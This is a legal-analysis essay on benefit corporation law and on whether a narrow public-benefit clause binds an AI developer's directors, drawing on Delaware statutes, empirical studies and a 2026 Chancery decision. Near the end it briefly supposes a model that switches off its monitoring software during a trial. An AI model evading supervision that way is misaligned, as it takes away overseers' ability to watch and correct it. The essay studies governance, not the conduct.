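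B Lab's *Minnesota*, a page on the legal requirements for its certification, recommends the general form as the best way to preserve a company's values. A specific benefit corporation can qualify only if it adds two clauses to its charter. One commits the company to a material positive impact on society and the environment as a whole, and the other reproduces the list of seven interests. A company that chose the specific form to keep its purpose narrow would have to give up much of that narrowness to be certified.

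### Verified objectives in France

French law relies less on directors' deliberations and more on outside checks. Since 2019 the Commercial Code has allowed a company to call itself a *société à mission*, or company with a mission, if its charter sets out a purpose, one or more social and environmental objectives, and arrangements for monitoring them. A mission committee, which must include at least one employee, monitors the company's progress and reports to shareholders every year. Small companies can appoint a single person instead. An independent body verifies, usually every two years, whether the company has respected its objectives, and the company publishes the opinion. The code does not require numerical targets, but the need for verification favors objectives that can be checked. A verifier could establish much more easily whether a developer had tested each model for biological-weapons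 risk before release than whether it had benefited humanity. If the opinion is negative, a public prosecutor or any interested person can ask a court to order the company to stop describing itself as a *société à mission*. That procedure threatens the company's reputation, but it does not let the court order tests the company had failed to run.

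## How have companies worded their specific benefits, and did concrete promises hold?

Delaware's law and the Model Legislation both let founders choose the wording of a specific benefit, and most of the largest PBCs have promised very little. Their charters name worthy aims, but an outsider could hardly tell if the company neglected them. A few companies promised something definite, such as a fixed share of revenue for charity or a ban on selling users' data. Those promises are far easier to check, but there is little evidence that they last once the people in control no longer want to keep them.

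### Four studies of Delaware companies

State statistics don't separate benefit corporations from other corporations, so researchers have had to build their own samples. *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations 90 Days Out* (Plerhoples 2014) examined the first 55 Delaware PBCs, all of which adopted that status within about three months of the law taking effect. The sample can show what founders hoped to do, but it is too early to show whether they did it.

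In *The Future or Fancy?*, Dorff, Hicks and Davidoff Solomon (2021) obtained a list of PBCs from Delaware's secretary of state and looked for outside investment in them between 2013 and 2019. They found 295 companies that had raised more than $2.5 billion in 707 funding rounds, over $870 million of it in 2019. Ordinary venture capital firms, which have to earn a profit for their own investors, took part alongside investors with social aims.

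The study did not sort companies by how they worded their benefits, but it suggests why a profit-seeking investor might tolerate a public benefit. Good startups are scarce, so an investor may accept an unusual legal form from promising founders, just as it might accept a smaller stake. The benefit may also cost the company little, or even help it sell. Dorff and colleagues found that PBCs with consumer products raised more money on average than other PBCs, which would be expected if some were using the form as advertising, though they also considered more innocent explanations.

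The other two studies deal with the charters themselves. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon (2021), in *The “Value” of a Public Benefit Corporation*, read the benefit statements of fourteen prominent PBCs. Dammann (2024), in *Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations*, looked for clauses that would make the benefits harder to abandon and did not examine how the benefits were worded.

### Vague wording at the largest companies

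Fisch and Davidoff Solomon examined the four PBCs that then traded on a stock exchange and the ten that had raised the most venture capital. They found the companies' benefit statements "largely vague and aspirational", and judged that only one of the fourteen could be measured objectively. The sample is small, and they do not present it as typical. Companies with demanding investors may well be warier of costly promises than a small family business. But an AI developer that needs billions of dollars for computing resembles these companies more than it resembles a family business.

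The study's appendix prints thirteen of the statements, and they are even vaguer than they appear in the summary. None contains a number, a deadline, a prohibition or the name of an outside standard.

Six of the thirteen include some version of the Model Legislation's general benefit, a "material positive impact" on society. Two companies, Ripple Foods and Qwil, name no other benefit. Ripple, which makes non-dairy milk, promised such an impact "taken as a whole, assessed against a third-party standard". Its charter cites section 362 of the Delaware Code for this wording, but that section requires no third-party standard, so the drafters probably copied the wording from a form meant for another state. Delaware accepted Ripple's charter in 2014 and Qwil's in 2019, even though the statute calls for a "specific" benefit.

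Fisch and Davidoff Solomon give Ripple some credit for accepting an outside assessment and promising a positive overall effect. But they ask whether Ripple could use less environmentally friendly packaging if it made the product safer for customers, which the charter does not settle. Because Ripple also chooses the standard for the assessment, a shareholder who objected to the packaging would have no fixed measure to cite.

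The one statement they considered measurable is "Lending to Students of Low-Income Backgrounds", from the student lender MPower. An outsider with access to the loan records could count the borrowers and check their incomes. But the charter doesn't say how low an income has to be or what share of the loans should go to such students, so MPower could move almost entirely to wealthy borrowers and still point to the few poorer ones it had left. The benefit also describes MPower's business, so the company gives up little by promising it as long as that business is profitable.

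Two other statements in the appendix seem to deserve more credit than they got. Meow Wolf, an arts company, "shall employ artists and creatives" to make immersive exhibits. If it dismissed them all and stopped making exhibits, the breach would be clear. Data.World, a data company, named three purposes, one of which is to serve as an accessible historical repository of the world's data. It would plainly fail at that if it closed the repository to the public. Neither clause specifies how much the company must do, but each describes an activity whose complete absence would be obvious. Global Uprising's statement is much vaguer. It promised to use its business "to inspire social and environmental change", which almost any company that advertises could claim to do.

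### What the listed companies wrote

The benefit statements of the four listed companies in the study differ in how much of them an outsider could test. The table orders the statements roughly from most to least testable.

| Company | Words from the charter | What an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|
| Lemonade, an insurer | "insurance products where charitable giving is a core feature" | Whether the giving has stopped, but not whether it is large enough |
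| Laureate, a higher education company | "diverse education programs delivered online and on premises" | Whether it still teaches, though the board decides which programs are appropriate |
| Vital Farms, a food company | "bringing ethically produced food to the table" | How it treats animals, but the charter names no standard for "ethically" |
| Veeva, a software company | "help make the industries we serve more productive" | Very little, since many other things affect an industry's productivity |

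Lemonade's charter is better than its critics suggest, because it ties the company's public benefit to charitable giving, which leaves a record. In their main discussion, Fisch and Davidoff Solomon mock the aim of being "the world's most loved insurance company" and ask whose love the company is seeking. But they took that phrase from a news article, not from the charter, which they reprint in the appendix.

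The term "core feature" leaves unclear how much Lemonade must donate. The company keeps a flat fee from its customers' premiums, pays claims from the rest and donates what is left to charities the customers choose. In 2019 it gave away $631,000 on revenue of $63 million, or about 1%. In 2020 it gave more than $1 million, more than in the previous three years combined. A shareholder might find 1% of revenue far too little for a core feature. The directors could reply that Lemonade had never made a profit, while the largest American companies give away about 1% of their *profits*. Both positions are reasonable, because the charter gives neither a percentage nor the figure to apply it to.

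Laureate's statement has a different weakness, which is that the board it is supposed to guide also decides what it covers. The company promises to benefit society through its programs "as the board of directors may from time to time determine". A promise of "appropriate" safety testing would have the same weakness, because the board would decide what counts as appropriate.

Vital Farms lists six benefits, among them "bringing joy to our customers" and "forging an enduring profitable business". The latter is a strange public benefit to list, although a lasting business does help its workers and suppliers as well as its shareholders. Its inclusion means that directors who cut spending on animal welfare could say they were serving one of the company's public benefits at the expense of another, and the charter doesn't say which comes first.

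Veeva was already a large listed company when it converted to a PBC in early 2021. It promised to help make industries more productive and to create "high-quality employment opportunities" in the communities where it operates. A successful software company would probably do both anyway. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon point out that Veeva's founder and chief executive controls it through shares with extra votes, so in practice the company's direction depends far more on him than on the charter.

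### Clauses that would protect the benefit

A well-worded benefit is of limited use if the company can easily delete it. Dammann therefore coded 359 charters by hand. Nineteen came from PBCs, covering every one that had traded on a stock exchange by the end of 2023 except a shell company that had not yet acquired a business. The other 340 came from ordinary companies, with twenty matched by state, size and years on the market to each of the seventeen PBCs that had financial data.

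The most direct protection is a supermajority requirement, under which the company needs more than a bare majority of votes to change its benefit or give up its PBC status. Only four of the nineteen companies had one. Thirteen of the other fifteen used one to protect other parts of their charters, so their lawyers evidently knew how to write such a clause, and either didn't think of using it for the public benefit or their clients preferred not to.

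Nine of the PBCs had dual-class shares, which give some shareholders, usually the founders, more votes per share than others. A table in the same paper shows a far higher proportion for both PBCs and ordinary companies, so its comparison between the two groups is hard to rely on. Dual-class shares can protect a mission from impatient investors while the founders believe in it, but if the founders lose interest, they can use the same votes to resist anyone who still cares about it. Eleven companies had at least one of dual-class shares and the supermajority requirement, so only two had both.

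In other respects the PBCs were almost the same as ordinary companies. None of them made it easier for shareholders to sue over a neglected benefit, for instance by offering to pay the shareholders' legal costs. All seventeen matched PBCs and every ordinary company in the comparison shielded directors from personal liability. On a six-point scale of clauses that insulate the board from shareholder pressure, the PBCs averaged 5.06 and the ordinary companies 5.00. The two groups also had similar board members and similar ratings for environmental and social performance.

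The PBCs paid out less in dividends relative to their assets and had less debt. Dammann suggests that they may have been saving money for their social aims, but he calls this conjecture, and seventeen companies are too few to rule out other explanations.

Dammann is more optimistic about these companies than most of his numbers seem to justify. Twelve of the nineteen held a certificate from B Lab, either directly or through a subsidiary. Sixteen had a certificate, a supermajority requirement or dual-class shares, any of which could show that they were serious. Dammann thinks this eases the fear that companies adopt the form only for show. He also found that companies whose law firms had more experience with listed PBCs were more likely to have protective clauses, and he concludes that legislators should give market participants time to learn.

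That may be right about the law firms, although companies that care about their mission may also seek out experienced lawyers. But the certificates shouldn't count for much here because, as Dammann himself says, a certificate describes how a company behaved in the past and doesn't bind it in the future. Four out of nineteen is the more useful figure for judging whether a safety promise would hold if a company's leaders changed their minds.

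### Kickstarter, Ello and Patagonia

Some smaller or privately owned companies made bolder promises. Kickstarter, a website where the public helps fund creative projects, became a Delaware PBC in 2015. In its unusually detailed charter, it promised to give 5% of its after-tax profit each year to arts education and groups fighting inequality. It also promised never to sell users' data and not to use loopholes to reduce its taxes.

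An accountant with the company's books could check the donation in an afternoon. The ban on selling data is just as clear in principle, because a single sale would break it. But a sale would leave no public trace, and people could argue over whether sharing data with a business partner counts as one. The tax promise is the hardest to apply, because companies and tax lawyers disagree about where sensible planning ends and a loophole begins. A shareholder would therefore probably need an extreme case to prove a breach.

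Kickstarter also made broader statements, such as describing itself in its report for 2018 as supporting "a more creative and equitable world". Soon afterwards, it opposed its employees' attempt to form a union and allegedly dismissed two of the organizers. The employees then voted to unionize by 46 to 37. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, the company announced that it would lay off up to 45% of its staff. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon ask how anyone should weigh this against the company's good works. Kickstarter's definite promises did not address these events, because they concerned profits, data and taxes. Its broad commitment to equity seemed relevant, but was too vague to establish whether opposing a union breached it.

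The same account reports that Kickstarter was donating 5% of its profits, but does not give the amounts. If the report is right, Kickstarter was keeping its clearest promise, though that promise requires no donation in years without a profit, when giving would be hardest. The account does not cover the data and tax promises. Checking whether Kickstarter kept them would require its contracts with business partners and its tax returns.

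Ello, a social network that drew a burst of attention in 2014 as an alternative to Facebook, became a PBC that year. Its charter barred it from selling users' data and from showing paid advertising, the usual ways for a free social network to make money. The bans involved no percentage to calculate and had no exception for bad years, and users could verify the advertising ban by looking at the site.

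Ello's charter also required the company to make any buyer accept the same restrictions as a term of the sale contract. A charter binds only the company that filed it, so without this requirement a buyer could have acquired the website and user accounts without being bound by the restrictions.

The weak point is enforcement after the sale. Once the buyer has paid, the seller has little reason to police the contract and may no longer exist. Users would care, but they could not enforce the contract unless it gave them rights. Talenthouse, a platform for artists, later bought Ello, and the site went offline in 2023. The terms of the sale would show whether Ello carried out its duty to pass on the restrictions, but not whether Talenthouse respected them. The site's closure doesn't prove that either way, though it does illustrate that promises like these can restrict how a company runs its service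 without requiring it to keep the service running.

Patagonia, the outdoor clothing company, became a California benefit corporation in 2012. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon cite its "commitment to environmental responsibility" as an example of a very specific purpose. That phrase is narrower than "the good of society", but it would be nearly as hard to measure. The checkable part of Patagonia's articles is a promise to give 1% of its annual net revenue to environmental organizations.

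Patagonia's 1% commitment is based on revenue, a much tougher base than the profit used for Kickstarter's 5%. For a company with $100 million in revenue and $4 million in after-tax profit, Patagonia's formula would cost $1 million and Kickstarter's $200,000. If the profit then disappeared, the company would still owe the revenue-based donation. Revenue is also harder to reduce through accounting choices, such as paying executives more or bringing forward an expense.

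Patagonia has kept its environmental mission through a change of ownership, but the change did not test the promise, because nobody who wanted to end the company's donations had the power to do so. In 2022 the founder's family transferred the voting shares to a trust that protects the company's purpose, and the rest to a nonprofit that fights environmental damage. The family evidently did not think the charter was enough by itself, since it also chose carefully who would hold the votes.

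### Promises under pressure from investors and buyers

Fisch and Davidoff Solomon look most closely at two companies that were not PBCs at the time. One of them, Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade goods, was certified by B Lab when it went public in 2015. It talked of using business for social good and had said it intended to become a PBC. In the third quarter of 2016 it lost $2.5 million on revenue of $88 million, and investors grew impatient. The board replaced the chief executive, the company laid off 8% of its staff, and it later gave up its certification.

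The two professors call Etsy's experience "real evidence" that market forces can take over a PBC, but it is weaker evidence than that because Etsy never put a benefit in its charter. It does show how quickly a company can drop a commitment that depends on a voluntary certificate. Removing a charter provision would have required a shareholder vote, though the same impatient shareholders would have been voting.

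Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, had promised to give 7.5% of its pretax profits to charity through a foundation. Unilever, a consumer goods company, bought it in 2000. The founders have said that the board's duties to shareholders forced them to sell, but other writers dispute this. Ben & Jerry's later became a PBC under Unilever's ownership and continued to campaign on social issues. In 2015 Unilever gave the foundation $2.8 million, or about half a percent of Ben & Jerry's revenue.

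The half a percent and the 7.5% are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of revenue and the second a share of pretax profits. A gift of $2.8 million would equal 7.5% of pretax profits if those profits were about $37 million, or 6.7% of revenue. The gift fell short of the old formula if Ben & Jerry's earned more than that, and exceeded it if the company earned less. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon looked for recent financial information on the brand's and the foundation's web pages and found none. Before the sale, Ben & Jerry's was a listed company, so anyone could have done the calculation from its published accounts. Afterwards, the promise still gave an exact percentage, but outsiders could no longer see the figure it applied to.

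### What makes a promise checkable

A promised percentage therefore helps only if the charter also says what it is a percentage of and somebody publishes the figures. The second condition is harder to meet. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon cite a study of 697 benefit corporations in Nevada that found only one with the required annual report on its website. Later studies of various states found better compliance, but mostly still below 20%. A founder who promises a percentage would be wise to have the charter require an annual public statement, as section 366 allows, that includes the profit or revenue figure.

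A company can meet even a precise, public numerical promise cheaply. Dorff and colleagues describe Warby Parker, an eyewear company that is not a PBC. It gives away a pair of glasses for every pair it sells, but the donated glasses are a different, far cheaper kind, so it is not giving away half of everything it makes, as the promise might suggest. A company can also call itself carbon neutral by paying others to offset its emissions, at an average price of $3.30 a ton in 2015. Neither company would be lying, because each promise counts something that is easy to count and the company supplies the least expensive version of it.

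Safety promises would be especially open to this. If a charter required every AI model to undergo a safety test before release, a short automated questionnaire would arguably satisfy it. Naming the test would prevent that, but the test could become outdated. Naming an outside standard could be a good compromise if an independent body keeps it current. Ripple's and Qwil's charters mention a standard but don't name one.

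Prohibitions avoid some of these problems. A promise of "no paid advertising" has no base figure to manipulate and can't be met with a token effort, and one clear example proves a breach. Prohibitions work best when outsiders can see the forbidden act, and they can see an advertisement more easily than a data sale, which is usually hidden. The release of an AI model is also highly visible. A ban on releasing a model before a named laboratory has published its test results would therefore be easier to check than Ello's ban on selling data, and closer in that respect to its ban on advertising.

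Companies use deadlines the least of these devices. Even Kickstarter's and Patagonia's yearly donations don't build towards a target. A deadline would matter most for a promise to develop something, such as a better method for detecting misuse, because without one the directors can always say that the work is continuing.

Fisch and Davidoff Solomon recommend that a listed PBC choose one main purpose, state which goals come first when they conflict, and express its goals in terms that outsiders can measure. Their examples include fewer workplace accidents and a net-zero carbon footprint. They do not claim that this would be enough. Clear wording makes it obvious when a company departs from its stated purpose, but someone still has to be willing and able to object.

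The cases support their caution. Patagonia's owners wanted to keep its promise, Kickstarter's donation cost nothing in a bad year, and Ello's restrictions ended up in a sale contract that its users did not control. None of these companies is known to have kept a burdensome promise against the wishes of the people who ran it. A few famous examples can't show that this never happens, since a company that quietly obeys an unwelcome clause would attract no attention.

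A founder who wants a promise to last after they leave needs a clause that is easy to check and hard to delete. It is unclear how many companies have such a clause, because one study graded the wording of the benefits and the other counted the protective clauses. The four charters that Dammann found with a supermajority requirement may well protect statements as vague as Veeva's.

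## Does a narrow purpose bind directors more tightly than a broad mission?

A narrow purpose binds Delaware directors somewhat more tightly than a broad mission, but less than its wording suggests. It gives directors a specific danger to consider and makes it easier to tell whether they ignored it. A narrow purpose probably won't lead a court to examine their decision more closely, because the statute that protects PBC directors applies equally to precise and vague benefits.

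Saying that a charter binds a board can mean that the directors must weigh a particular interest, that an outsider could tell if they neglected it, that a court would review their decision closely, or that neglect would have consequences such as a court order or damages. One of these can be true without the others. For example, a missing benefit report is easy to spot but usually carries no penalty.

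### The three parts of section 365

Section 365(a) of the Delaware Code requires PBC directors to balance three interests but sets no weights for them.

Under the safe harbor in subsection (b), directors meet their fiduciary duties in a balancing decision if the decision is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary ...". The last condition is very easy to satisfy. Read literally, it requires only that one person of sound judgment would approve the decision, even if most would reject it. The subsection also provides that directors owe no duty to people merely because those people have an interest in the public benefit. A charter that commits the company to preventing attacks therefore gives the possible victims no claim against the directors.

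Subsection (c) deals with conflicts of interest and bad faith. Owning the company's shares does not in itself give a director a conflict, unless it would in an ordinary company. A founder with shares worth billions would therefore usually count as disinterested when voting on a delay that would reduce the value of those shares.

Subsection (c) also provides that, without a conflict of interest, a failure to balance is neither bad faith nor disloyalty "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides". This rule applies only when deciding whether the charter can free directors from paying damages, which Delaware does not allow for bad faith or disloyalty, and whether the company can reimburse their legal costs and any sums they have to pay.

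### The first court decision

Judges had almost no occasion to apply these rules for thirteen years. Weil's *Delaware Public Benefit Corporations*, a law firm's commentary, counts nearly two dozen PBCs that are publicly traded or plan to be soon, but describes the case law on PBC directors' duties as scarce. Vice Chancellor Cook issued the court's first decision addressing PBCs on July 29, 2026, in *Drakes Landing Associates, L.P. v. Tilden Park Capital Management, L.P.* (2026), according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*.

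The company in the case was MPower, the student lender whose benefit statement was the only one Fisch and Davidoff Solomon considered measurable. In January 2025 it was short of the $17 million in cash that its loan agreements required. Two investment funds, which had already lent it nearly $109 million, offered $20 million more in return for the right to convert the old debt into shares. The final conversion price was $2.25 a share, compared with $15.50 in MPower's last financing round in 2021. Conversion would raise the funds' stake from about 25% to nearly 85%.

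Three independent directors formed a committee, hired their own lawyers and financial adviser, looked for a less dilutive deal, and then approved the funds' offer. Holders of more than half the shares had objected and asked for a vote. The company's lawyer and chief executive had also recommended a vote, but the company never held one. A group of shareholders sued, arguing that the committee should have searched harder for a better deal.

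Delaware's *Revlon* rule requires the directors of an ordinary company to seek the best price for shareholders when they sell control of it. Cook held that PBC directors have no such duty, because it would contradict the balancing requirement. He left open whether a court should still apply "enhanced scrutiny", the closer review courts normally give a sale of control, and ask whether the directors' balancing was within the range of reasonableness. He did not have to decide this because the shareholders had not alleged enough to overcome the safe harbor.

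Cook's treatment of the safe harbor's conditions matters more for AI safety than his ruling on price. The shareholders had conceded that the committee was disinterested. The statute doesn't define "informed", so Cook turned to the duty of care, which requires directors to learn all the important information reasonably available to them. The usual test for a breach is gross negligence, which in Delaware company law means something close to recklessness, and the shareholders conceded that they could not show it. Cook compared the condition about sound judgment to the rule against waste. To break that rule, a company would "literally have to get nothing whatsoever for what it gave", and MPower had received badly needed cash.

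Cook did not consider what MPower's specific benefit required. The shareholders complained only about the price, though they could have alleged that the committee never asked whether the funds, once in control, would continue lending to students from low-income backgrounds. The case therefore did not test whether measurability helps bind directors, even though MPower's benefit was unusually measurable.

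Not For Private Gain (2025), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring plans, told the attorneys general of California and Delaware that a PBC's obligation to its public benefit is "toothless in practice", and that shareholders had never enforced one in a reported case. *Drakes Landing* does not change that record. No published Delaware decision appears to have interpreted the wording of a specific benefit, so one can only predict how a judge would treat a narrow one.

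The decision is also a limited guide to future rulings, and *Delaware Court of Chancery Holds That Statutory Safe Harbor Protects PBC Directors* (Glover and Korn, 2026) cautions against reading too much into it. Cook ruled before either side had presented evidence, the shareholders' concessions had weakened their complaint, and a higher court could disagree with him.

### One failed test under two charters

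A hypothetical AI developer shows what the wording can change. The company runs a dangerous-capability test on a finished model to check whether it could help someone cause serious harm. The model fails because testers, with some persistence, get usable advice on spreading a pathogen. Fixing the problem would delay the launch by three months and cost $400 million in lost sales. The directors vote to launch on schedule with an extra filter that their own safety team considers inadequate.

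One version of the charter names the company's public benefit as "AI that benefits humanity", and the other names it as "reducing the risk of catastrophic misuse of the company's models".

Under both charters, the directors have to weigh the $400 million and the danger to the public, because possible victims are among the people the company materially affects. But under the broad charter, the directors can also argue that launching promotes the specific benefit, because doctors, students and programmers would get a better tool three months sooner.

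The narrow charter removes this argument. Better homework help does nothing to reduce catastrophic misuse, so the specific benefit counts almost entirely in favor of the delay. The directors may still launch, but they have to accept that they are giving up some of that benefit for the other interests. They also can't easily argue that an early launch would keep customers away from a more careless rival, since the clause covers only the company's own models. Their best remaining argument is that watching real users would teach the company how to prevent misuse of later models. This has some merit, but it would be more convincing if the safety team agreed.

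A narrow purpose also makes neglect easier to see. If the board's minutes record an hour's discussion of revenue and none of misuse, anyone who compares them with the narrow charter will notice the gap. Under the broad charter, a paragraph in the minutes about the model's value to hospitals would show that the directors had considered their public benefit.

Patagonia's charter lists a "Just, Equitable and Supportive Working Environment" as one of its specific benefits. In June 2024 the company gave ninety customer service workers three days to choose between moving to another city and leaving with severance pay. Joo argues in *Can Entity Law Cure Corporate Social Irresponsibility?* (2025) that the charter's statement is so vague that even a shareholder who sued could not prove a violation.

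The clause about catastrophic misuse is clearer, but it would still be much easier to show that directors had done nothing than that they had done too little. The directors in the example did add a filter. To decide whether it was enough, they might compare the cost of a delay with the harm it would prevent. If they valued the harm from a successful attack at $1 trillion, a $400 million delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of one by at least 1 in 2,500. One adviser might estimate the reduction at 1 in 1,000, which would make the delay worth $1 billion. Another might say 1 in 10,000, which would make it worth $100 million. The narrow charter gives the directors a reason to ask for these estimates, but it does not settle which one to believe or how much weight to give the result.

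### Why a court would not look harder

The safe harbor depends on how the directors reached their decision, and hardly at all on how well it promotes the benefit. The table shows how four versions of the board's vote, all leading to the same launch, would probably fare.

| How the directors reached the decision | Broad charter | Narrow charter |
|---|---|---|
| They studied the failed test, took advice and launched | Safe harbor applies | Safe harbor applies |
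| They recklessly failed to ask for the test results | Safe harbor doubtful, though they can point to other effects on humanity that they studied | Safe harbor very doubtful |
| They saw the results but discussed only revenue | Failure to balance is possible to show, but they can present wide use of the model as the benefit | Failure to balance is much easier to show |
| They had large personal bonuses that depended on the launch date | No safe harbor | No safe harbor |

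The most realistic threat to a safety commitment is a board that studies the problem and launches anyway, and a narrow purpose binds such a board no more tightly than a broad one. Its directors are informed, and they are disinterested unless they stand to gain something that other shareholders would not. If Cook's comparison with waste applies to product launches, they also meet the last condition, because the company gets revenue in return for the risk. The waste test suits bad bargains, where a judge can compare what the company gave with what it got, so it is poorly suited to a launch in which the company gets the money and other people bear the danger.

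Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo describe the last condition slightly differently, as requiring that the decision have a rational purpose, which would leave more room to challenge a truly reckless launch. A shareholder could also argue that what counts as sound judgment depends on what the company is for, so a decision that makes sense for a company devoted to humanity in general might be senseless for one devoted to preventing misuse. The argument is reasonable, but it would probably succeed only in an extreme case, such as a launch that the directors themselves expected to end in disaster, and a small and disputed risk would not be enough.

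Courts can be very tolerant of board decisions at ordinary companies. Joo recounts how the board of Occidental Petroleum decided to spend $50 million on a museum for its chairman's private art collection and pledged another $35 million to run it. The Delaware courts accepted that the museum could bring the company goodwill. Greco and Guarnera conclude that section 365(b) in effect writes the business judgment rule into statute for PBCs, which suggests that courts would be similarly tolerant of a PBC board.

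A court might review the directors' decision more closely if the developer were selling itself to a competitor. Under this enhanced scrutiny, a judge considers whether the directors' goal was reasonable and whether their actions fitted it. If Delaware courts adopt the version for PBCs that Cook described, narrow wording could affect the outcome, because a judge can more easily assess whether a sale fits the goal of reducing misuse than the goal of benefiting humanity. Courts reserve this review for certain recurring situations, such as changes of control, and a product launch is not normally one of them.

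### What follows from a breach

If a shareholder proved that the directors never considered misuse, the usual remedy under either charter would be an injunction, a court order to do or not do something. Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo write that a shareholder who challenges the board's balancing has to seek an injunction rather than damages, unless the directors had a conventional conflict of interest.

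An injunction would help most before the launch, since a company can withdraw a model but not the advice the model has already given. Even then, it might achieve little. If the directors' mistake was failing to consider the test results, they could consider them and then vote for the same launch.

The safe harbor can also protect outsiders who pressed for the decision. Because it deems the directors to have met their duties, no one else can have aided a breach. Cook therefore dismissed the claim that the two funds had aided a breach by the MPower committee. An investor that urged the hypothetical developer to launch early could rely on the same reasoning, but Glover and Korn note that the investor could still face claims over its own conduct.

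### The exception that founders can write

The words "unless the certificate of incorporation so provides" allow founders to make a failure to balance more costly. They could add a clause such as:

*A director's failure to satisfy the balancing requirement with respect to the risk of catastrophic misuse shall constitute an act not in good faith and a breach of the duty of loyalty.*

Nearly every large company's charter has a provision that frees directors from damages, and without such a clause, that provision still protects directors who forget about misuse. The clause could make them pay the company's losses themselves, and the company might be unable to reimburse them. Founders might not be able to limit the exception to one kind of failure, as this draft does, but a statute that lets them cover every failure to balance probably lets them cover only some.

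The MPower shareholders argued, too late, that the committee did no balancing at all and so acted in bad faith. Cook observed in a footnote that the default rule in section 365(c) seemed to rule out this argument if the relevant conflicts are those of the directors who made the decision. The statute does not specify whether a conflict elsewhere on the board would count, and Cook did not pursue the question because the defendants had not relied on the provision. Glover and Korn advise PBCs to check whether their charters change the default, but they don't name any that do.

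Opting in would leave the safe harbor in place. Directors who study the failed test and launch anyway have met their duties, so the clause would not apply to them. It could apply only to directors who were uninformed, did no real balancing or made an indefensible choice.

Damages are also an awkward remedy for harm to the public, because they compensate the company. If a criminal used the model in an attack and the victims' families won billions from the developer, the directors might owe the company a great deal. But if the company earned $400 million from the launch and never had to pay the victims, it would have no obvious loss to recover.

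The clause would suit a narrow purpose better than a broad one, because few sensible people would risk their savings on a duty to balance the interests of humanity correctly. A director can more easily comply with a duty to consider catastrophic misuse, by putting it on the agenda, reading the test results and recording the reasons for the decision. Even so, some good candidates might decline to join the board, and others might commission unnecessary reports to protect themselves.

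### How narrow wording could help prove that a board was uninformed

The best argument for a narrow purpose is that it helps a shareholder show that directors did not make the informed decision the safe harbor requires. A failed misuse test is plainly important information for a company whose stated benefit is reducing misuse. Directors who never asked for the result would struggle to explain why they thought they knew enough.

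Narrow wording also makes the evidence easier to look for. Shareholders of a Delaware company can ask to inspect certain records before they sue, and Cook criticized the MPower shareholders for not doing so. A shareholder of the hypothetical developer could ask for the board papers on catastrophic misuse. If there were none, their absence would be much better evidence than the MPower shareholders had. A request for papers on the benefit of humanity might be too broad to help, since even sales presentations could fall within it.

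*Drakes Landing* complicates this argument. Cook wrote that shareholders must allege facts suggesting that the directors failed to inform themselves "as to the three interests" they must balance. Sidley's *Court of Chancery Confirms No Price-Maximization Duty on Public Benefit Corporation Directors* (2026) and Glover and Korn both take this to mean a failure on all three. On that reading, a shareholder who proved that the directors knew nothing about misuse could still lose, because any board that launches a product has studied the revenue and so has informed itself about one of the three interests.

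That can hardly be right. Directors who considered only two of the three interests have not balanced all three, and Klinger-Wilensky and DiVincenzo thought a suit needed to allege a failure to pursue only one of them. Cook was also describing what shareholders would have to allege under enhanced scrutiny, in a case where the shareholders had said nothing about the public benefit. A later judge could limit his words to that situation. Until one does, a shareholder with a strong complaint about safety would be wise to look for failures on the other two interests as well.

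A narrow purpose may have most of its practical effect through the directors' own lawyers. Greco and Guarnera recommend that boards record in their minutes how they considered each of the three interests. Lawyers for a company with the narrow charter would therefore want a paper on misuse before every major launch, and the directors would have to read about the failed test before they voted. Some might change their minds. Joo reports the view of Michael Dorff, a law professor who signed the letter to the attorneys general, that benefit corporation laws are good for reinforcement but not for enforcement, because they help companies that already want to behave well. Joo is more skeptical, and objects that the laws let directors choose whether to follow their consciences while giving a false impression of reform. The example fits both views, since the paper on misuse would inform a conscientious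 board but would also help an indifferent one qualify for the safe harbor.

### When a narrow purpose binds less

The comparison changes if the model gives no dangerous advice but, during a trial, switches off the software that monitors its behavior. Nobody has misused the model, so the narrow benefit does not apply. Directors under the narrow charter still have to consider the people an uncontrolled model could harm, but they have no specific benefit to weigh in favor of a delay. Directors under the broad charter do have one, because a model that evades supervision is clearly relevant to whether AI benefits humanity.

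The word "catastrophic" also leaves out lesser harms, such as thefts from thousands of bank accounts by criminals using a model. The directors could cite their narrow purpose to justify spending the whole safety budget on pathogens.

Broad wording, like the general duty in the Model Legislation, covers new risks without an amendment. A narrow clause might have to be amended to cover them, and the company's leaders might not propose the amendment if the new risk was expensive to address.

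Founders can avoid much of this trade-off. The narrow charter was useful in the first example because it did not count the ordinary advantages of launching as part of the public benefit, and a charter can do that without excluding other dangers. A benefit such as "reducing the risk that the company's models cause or enable serious harm to the public" would cover misuse, loss of control and large-scale fraud, but it still would not count better homework help. It would be harder to measure than a clause about pathogens alone, and the directors could choose which harms to work on first, but it would probably serve a safety-minded founder better than either of the two charters.

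### Older limits on a company's purpose

Purpose clauses once had much more force. As Joo explains, states used to require each charter to state a specific business purpose, and shareholders could challenge acts outside it as *ultra vires* ("beyond the powers"). In the best-known example, the English case *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company v. Riche* (1875), a company formed to make railway carriages had agreed to finance the building of a railway in Belgium. The House of Lords held that the contract was void and that even unanimous shareholder approval could not have made it valid.

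This hurt people who did business with a company in good faith without studying its purposes. Lawyers responded by drafting ever longer lists of purposes, and most states eventually let founders write that the company may pursue any lawful business. A company with that clause can hardly act outside its purposes.

Section 124 of the Delaware Code preserves a small part of the old doctrine. An act is no longer invalid merely because the company lacked the power to do it. But a shareholder can still ask a court to stop the act, the company can seek compensation from the directors or officers responsible, and the state's attorney general can sue to stop unauthorized business or dissolve the company. If the act is part of a contract, the court can set the contract aside only if everyone who signed it is party to the case and the result would be fair. The court may then award them compensation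 for their losses, but not for the profits they expected to make.

The doctrine would not help a shareholder stop the launch of the model that failed its test, because naming a public benefit does not limit a company's business. Selling a dangerous model might be a poor way to reduce misuse, but a company whose charter also contains the usual lawful-business clause would still have the power to do it. California's general corporation law makes a similar distinction, according to Joo. Founders there must use the standard statement of purpose and may add to it only "by way of limitation".

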